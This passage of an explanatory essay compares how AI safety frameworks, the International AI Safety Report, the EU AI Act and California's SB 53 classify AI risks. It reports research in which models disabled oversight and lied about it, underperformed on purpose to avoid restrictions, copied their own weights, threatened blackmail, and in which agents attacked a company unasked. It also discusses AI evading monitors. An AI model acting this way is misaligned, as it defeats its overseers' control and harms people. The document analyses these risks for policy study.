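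Refusals are a fairly weak defence even when nobody has stolen the model. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to refuse mostly changes the first few words of its answers. They also doubt that developers can make models completely resistant to trick prompts, because researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on a similar problem in image recognition without solving it. They therefore want several layers of defence, and testers who attack those layers with advantages such as full knowledge of how the defences work.

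The plan for addressing misalignment starts with better supervision. A person may be unable to evaluate the work of an AI more capable than she is, so two copies of the AI could point out flaws in each other's answers while she judges. Developers would also train the AI on a wider range of situations, especially those that make it fail. In case the AI is still misaligned, a monitoring program that takes little compute would check everything it does and pass the most suspicious cases to a more capable monitor. Shah and colleagues advise caution about training the AI on the monitor's verdicts, because the AI might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

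Checking who is logged in to the power grid might catch a saboteur, but it would miss an AI that alters its own maintenance records. Testers therefore look for misuse by acting as malicious users, and for misalignment by prompting or retraining the AI itself to attempt harm.

The two sets of defences can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although techniques that avoid this are possible in principle. They recommend control measures, models that are harder to manipulate and, especially, good governance. Sorting hazards by remedy is therefore not enough to show whether a remedy reduces overall risk.

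### Cases that fit badly

Suppose a government builds the grid AI itself and uses it to black out a neighbouring country. The developer intended the harm, so it is neither misuse nor misalignment. The AI expected the blackout, so it made no mistake, and the government could have prevented the harm alone, so the risk is not structural. The case fits none of the four classes, although it is a clear example of malevolent design.

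An employee who uses a company's model to do harm without permission is easier to classify, because the company did not intend the harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this "insider misuse" and concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. Those controls would do little if the company's leaders ordered the harm.

Deception can also make a case hard to classify. A saboteur might send the grid AI a forged certificate saying that the worn line is sound. If the AI believes it, the case is misuse alone, because the scheme does not count harm that the user intended as a mistake. But if the AI already prefers to put off repairs, and accepts the certificate to save money despite having sensor readings that contradict it, the case is both misuse and misalignment. Catching the saboteur would not change the AI's preference for delaying repairs.

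Shah and colleagues describe a similar mixture, in which a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They would combine the defences for both classes and leave later research to determine whether such mixtures need their own defences.

Google DeepMind divides loss of control among three of its four classes, depending on how it happens. It counts as misuse if someone deliberately sets an AI free, as misalignment if an AI escapes on its own, and as a structural risk if a society slowly hands over its decisions to AI.

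### How company safety frameworks sort risks

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk. These thresholds are based on what a model can do, regardless of who might intend the harm.

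Google DeepMind divides risks first by cause, then by capability. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, has one part on misuse, with thresholds for biological, nuclear and other weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The other part covers both misalignment and AI's ability to speed up AI research. The framework has no separate part on mistakes, and it mentions structural risks only as something that faster AI research could make worse.

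Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has classified misalignment differently from version to version. The February 2025 version covered misuse and deceptive alignment, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in a collection of AI policies. In September 2025, version 3.0 treated misuse, AI research and misalignment as three separate kinds of risk. Seven months later, the company merged misalignment and AI research into one category.

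Even for misalignment, Google DeepMind's trigger is an ability. The company watches for a model that can learn enough about its own situation, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Because a model that can evade oversight may not do so, the company may also consider the model's tendencies when it assesses the risk. Dividing hazards by cause also affects where safeguards apply. The misuse safeguards concern models the company releases to outsiders, while the misalignment safeguards also cover risky uses inside the company, where a misaligned model could do harm before its release.

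OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts risks first by capability. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It considers the cause of harm only when the company chooses safeguards, which it divides into those against malicious users and those against a misaligned model. The framework thus treats misalignment as one way a dangerous capability can cause harm rather than as a category of risk.

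This arrangement can leave gaps. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. That is true in the framework's main table, where a model with "High" biological ability needs safeguards against misuse but not against misalignment. But OpenAI also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model has High ability in any tracked category and can act for long periods without human direction.

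OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws, while keeping the earlier framework as its foundation. The document has four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It names misalignment as one source of loss of control, alongside deception and self-improvement. The earlier framework instead places misalignment among the safeguards.

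METR's comparison also includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so capability thresholds were part of Anthropic's approach in 2025. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the comparison does not describe the current version.

A company can measure capability before any harm occurs, without guessing at intentions. But a test of hacking ability before the Hugging Face breach could have shown OpenAI only that its agents were able to break into another company, not that they would do it unasked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and early evidence that the then unreleased model Astra might reach the highest cyber threshold as reasons for urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

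### Several labels instead of one class

Another approach is to describe each risk along several dimensions instead of assigning it to a single class. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses seven dimensions, each with two or three possible labels. Some psychiatrists already describe patients in a similar way, by several traits as well as by a diagnosis. The table applies Chin's dimensions to two versions of the blackout, an example Chin does not discuss.

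| Dimension | The choice | The saboteur | The ten suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something unwanted, or fails at something wanted | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Humans | Both |
| Polarity | One agent or several | One | Several |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Direct chain | Cascade |
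| Reach | Mainly the people involved, or third parties | Third parties | Third parties |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | Direct | Direct |

The intent and competency labels nearly reproduce the three-part list. Misuse is intentional and competent, a system that breaks is unintentional and incompetent, and the hospital scheduler is unintentional and competent. The match is imperfect. The reversed reward of 2019 would be grouped with the scheduler, because the model was very good at something nobody wanted. A bungled attack that harms the wrong people can be intentional and incompetent, and the three-part list has no separate category for that combination.

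With these labels, the government that blacks out its neighbour is also easy to classify. The harm is intentional and humans caused it, whether or not they developed the AI. A mixed case can have several labels. Chin attaches suggested measures to many of the labels, such as checks on customers' identities for intentional harm and maps of how agents interact for harm that involves several of them. Someone faced with an unfamiliar risk could choose its labels and start from those measures.

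The drawback of Chin's scheme is its complexity. Six dimensions with two choices each and one with three make 192 possible combinations, far too many for a short incident form. Chin applies the scheme to only six risks, from biological weapons to environmental damage, and nine of the 42 entries in the summary table are "variable". The paper also estimates neither probability nor severity, so readers cannot tell from the labels which risk to tackle first.

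Even Chin, who devised the scheme, has difficulty labelling risks consistently. Chin describes the competency and order of gradual loss of control as variable in the discussion, but lists the risk as competent and first-order in the summary table. Chin also labels the reach of biological weapons and cyberattacks "internalized", meaning that the consequences stay mainly with those directly involved in the activity, although most victims of a pandemic or a blackout would have had no part in it.

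The most serious omission for an AI developer is a label for whether the AI is working against its developer. Chin labels sudden loss of control as competent, caused by AI and variable in intent. An obedient AI that does harm because nobody warned it of a danger could get the same labels as an AI that deceives its supervisors. Better information might be enough to prevent the first harm, but preventing the second would require monitoring that the AI cannot evade.

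## What governments classify: the International AI Safety Report, the EU and California

Governments use much shorter lists of hazards than Chin's 192 combinations of labels, which are too many for a minister's briefing or a statute. One list comes from the International AI Safety Report, and the EU and California have written others into law and official guidance.

### The International AI Safety Report

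The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the second full edition of the resulting report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. According to Bengio's page on the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The panel for the January 2025 edition included an official from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 list has no American nominee. The writers had full control of the content. They wrote for policymakers but made no policy recommendations.

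These documents cover general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks. The term describes breadth, not level of ability, so it would include an AGI, but most general-purpose AI is not AGI. The documents' examples include Midjourney, which generates images, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, neither of which is an AGI.

The writers sort risks into three categories. The last column of the table shows what they dropped after 2025.

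| Category | Source of harm | Headings in 2026 | Headings dropped since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People deliberately use AI to cause harm | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks | None, apart from changes of wording |
| Malfunctions | AI systems fail, or behave in unexpected and harmful ways | Reliability challenges; loss of control | Bias |
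| Systemic risks | Widespread use of AI across society and the economy | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy | Global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright |

A new heading, human autonomy, covers people who lose the habit of thinking critically because they rely on AI, and the emotional effects of AI companions.

Bengio explains in his foreword that the writers narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a separate UN scientific panel. The cuts therefore don't mean that the writers think privacy or bias has stopped mattering, but they do leave gaps. For example, if a general-purpose model treated cost as a measure of need, as the American health algorithm did, the case would have fitted under bias in the 2025 report, but the new one has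 no obvious heading for it.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of AI systems at Delft University of Technology, criticized the first edition for presenting its risks without reflecting on how complete the list was or how the writers had chosen them. The second edition partly addresses this criticism by explaining its narrower scope and acknowledging that its three categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

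### Loss of control as a malfunction

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a malfunction as the failure of a system "to operate as intended by its developer or user". A system that escapes its developer's control fits that definition if nobody wanted it to escape. A badly specified objective and a goal wrongly learned in training also look like faults in how a system was made.

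Classifying loss of control as a malfunction also has a practical justification. It makes loss of control a product defect, and the company that made the product is the obvious party to fix it. Dobbe would add the condition that the resulting harms not be called "unintended", because he objects to using that term for harms from foreseeable malfunctions. Loss of control is foreseeable, since the International AI Safety Report has a whole section on it.

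However, not every loss of control fits under malfunctions. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that someone might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think people should have less control over AI, and that some users may want to free an AI they have grown attached to. These cases involve deliberate human action, and the malicious ones would fit better under malicious use. The report also partly covers passive loss of control under human autonomy, a systemic risk.

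The bigger problem is that "malfunction" suggests a machine that works badly. The category includes both reliability and loss of control, but progress affects them differently. The International AI Safety Report says that newer models recall facts better. It also cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making those answers more accurate.

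Test results also mean different things for the two hazards. Suppose a model behaves well in 990 of 1,000 trials. If the worry is invented facts, this is useful evidence about how often the model will invent them in similar conditions. But if a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, the same result might show only how it behaves when tested. The category heading doesn't show this difference, but the International AI Safety Report does give loss of control its own remedies, such as examining a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning.

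The hospital scheduler falls between the two headings. It does what the hospital asked, so whether it "malfunctions" depends on whether the hospital intended a shorter average wait or good care. It is not loss of control as the International AI Safety Report uses the term, because the hospital can switch it off. The report refers milder unintended behaviour to its section on reliability, but the main list there covers invented information, poor reasoning, trouble with unfamiliar inputs, misuse of software tools and agents that fail to coordinate. That list does not include a single system that competently pursues an incomplete goal and that anyone could stop.

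### How strong the evidence on loss of control was

The International AI Safety Report concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control, which it defines as a situation where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts it cites consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

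In their analysis, an AI system would need three things: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has fewer opportunities than an agent with access to cloud computers, even if both run on the same model.

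The evidence on capabilities came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when they were told high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they lost track of their progress on long tasks. When they showed worrying behaviour, they typically failed in basic ways or researchers detected it.

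The evidence on propensity is harder to interpret. A model told to succeed at all costs may disable a monitor because of that instruction, so the experiment is clearer evidence that the model can do this than that it is inclined to. An early version of a leading chatbot threatened a user with blackmail, which nobody had intended. The International AI Safety Report considered it unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

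The International AI Safety Report drew on research published before December 2025, so its assessment predates the Hugging Face breach, in which agents got past real safeguards and attacked a real company. The breach still would not meet the report's definition, because OpenAI could end the agents' runs, but it makes "only in laboratory settings" harder to defend as a summary of the evidence.

### What "systemic risk" means in EU law

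In the scientific report, a terrorist's biological weapon is a risk from malicious use and mass unemployment is a systemic risk. In EU law the weapon is a systemic risk too. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses the term for large-scale danger from the most capable models. The definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has several parts:

- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
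- It must have a significant impact on the EU market. This can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes companies that build products on a model.

None of these parts concerns who caused the harm or what they intended. A bug, a terrorist and a misaligned system could all produce a systemic risk. The law also sorts models indirectly. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

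Where the AI Act does mention misuse, the term covers more than malicious use. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use outside a system's intended purpose that could result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Missy Cummings's overtrusting drivers would probably be misusing their cars under this definition, though they mean no harm. The category can therefore include both careless users and criminals, whom most of the classifications by intent would separate.

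The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in July 2025, contains more specific categories. Companies that sign it commit to a way of meeting their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories accept that they will often need to use safety measures that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

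CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these providers must always assess four risks. The table shows how they relate to the distinction between misuse and other causes, which the Code does not use to arrange them.

| Specified risk | Misuse or not |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Mainly misuse, since the usual fear is that a model helps someone make a weapon |
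| Cyber offence | Misuse when people direct the attack; not when agents attack unasked, as at Hugging Face |
| Harmful manipulation | Misuse when a propagandist directs it; not when a model manipulates people of its own accord |
| Loss of control | Not misuse, unless someone deliberately sets a system free |

Ordinary malfunction is not one of the four named risks, but it can still be covered because providers must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. Every provider has to assess the four named risks but may never assess a particular accident if it doesn't think of it.

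### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known by its bill number, SB 53, does make the type of act part of its definition of a "catastrophic risk". The table lists the definition's clauses.

| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| A "foreseeable and material risk" | Leaves out dangers that nobody could have anticipated, and trivial ones |
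| From a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model | Covers harm before release as well as after it |
| That the developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm | The model need not be the only cause |
| Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion | Either threshold is enough |
| From a single incident | Leaves out harm that builds up over many events |
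| In which the model does one of several listed things | Leaves out other causes, however deadly |

The last clause contains most of the classification, in a list of acts. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the first is expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second covers autonomous cyberattacks and crimes such as murder. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* lists loss of control as the third.

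The first act is misuse in nearly every case, and the third usually is not. The second could be either, since a person might order an autonomous attack or an agent might begin one by itself. The second act is defined by how independently the model acts. If spies approved every important step of a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage, a lawyer could therefore argue that it was not autonomous and fell outside the definition, even though it would clearly be misuse. The espionage campaign of 2025, in which people made a few decisions and the model did most of the work, would be hard to classify if its damage had been large enough.

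The definition excludes structural harm. If ten companies dismiss their staff in the same year, the dismissals are not a single incident, and losing a job is not property damage. Three accidents that kill 20 people each would not count either, although together they kill more than 50.

A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill that set a higher threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The $1 billion figure stayed the same. Because both thresholds apply to harm that has not yet happened, a developer has to estimate, for example, whether a future attack would kill 40 people or 60.

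The law applies to few companies. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's figure. A frontier developer is "large" if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million.

### One chlorine leak, classified three ways

Suppose chlorine escapes from a water treatment plant, kills 60 people and permanently damages the plant. An AI model large enough to fall under both laws played a part, in one of three versions of the event. In the first, attackers released the gas as a weapon, using expert instructions from the model. In the second, an AI agent escaped its operator's control and opened a valve. In the third, the model was running the plant as instructed and misread a gauge.

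| Question | Attackers with the model's help | Escaped agent | Misread gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a catastrophic risk in California? | Yes, as help with a chemical weapon | Yes, as loss of control | No, because it is not a listed act |
| Must a large developer's published safety framework address it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it one of the four risks in the EU Code? | Yes | Yes | No, though it may count as a major accident |
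| Is it a serious incident under the AI Act? | Probably, since indirect causes count | Yes | Yes |

The answers for California assume that the developer could have foreseen the danger. In that case, the law requires it to publish a description of how it assesses and reduces such risks, keep that description up to date, and summarise its assessments when it releases a model. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. The misread gauge falls outside the definition, so these requirements do not follow from it, even though the same number of people died. Other law, including rules on industrial safety and negligence, would still apply to the plant.

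EU law distinguishes less between the three versions. Before release, the provider must assess the first two, which are specifically named, and should find the third if it searches thoroughly for other risks. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, adds that signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before putting the model on the market.

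The cause matters even less after the leak, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. BCLP gives a two-day deadline for reporting that a model has led to such a disruption of infrastructure, and a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The two-day deadline could therefore apply to all three versions of the leak.

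A rule based on damage suits the first days after a disaster, when investigators may not know whether the cause was an attack, an escape or a bad reading. The company can report at once and argue about the cause later. California's definition instead tells developers which disasters to plan for, and "anything that kills more than 50 people" would be hard to plan for. But a developer can satisfy California's definition without planning for a deadly malfunction.

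Who receives an incident report in the EU also depends on the kind of product, not the kind of hazard. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) separates incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, which providers report to the AI Office, from incidents involving "high-risk" systems, which follow a different procedure under Article 73. The software that controls the chlorine might fall under the second procedure even if the model inside it falls under the first.

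### What is in force in late 2026

The International AI Safety Report has no legal force. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026, and the consolidated text of 27 July keeps the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Code of Practice remains voluntary, but the Act binds providers whether or not they sign the Code. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect in January 2026.

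The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the chlorine leaked this winter, the developer of the underlying model would already have duties under the Act, but the company that built the plant's control software probably would not yet have the high-risk duties.
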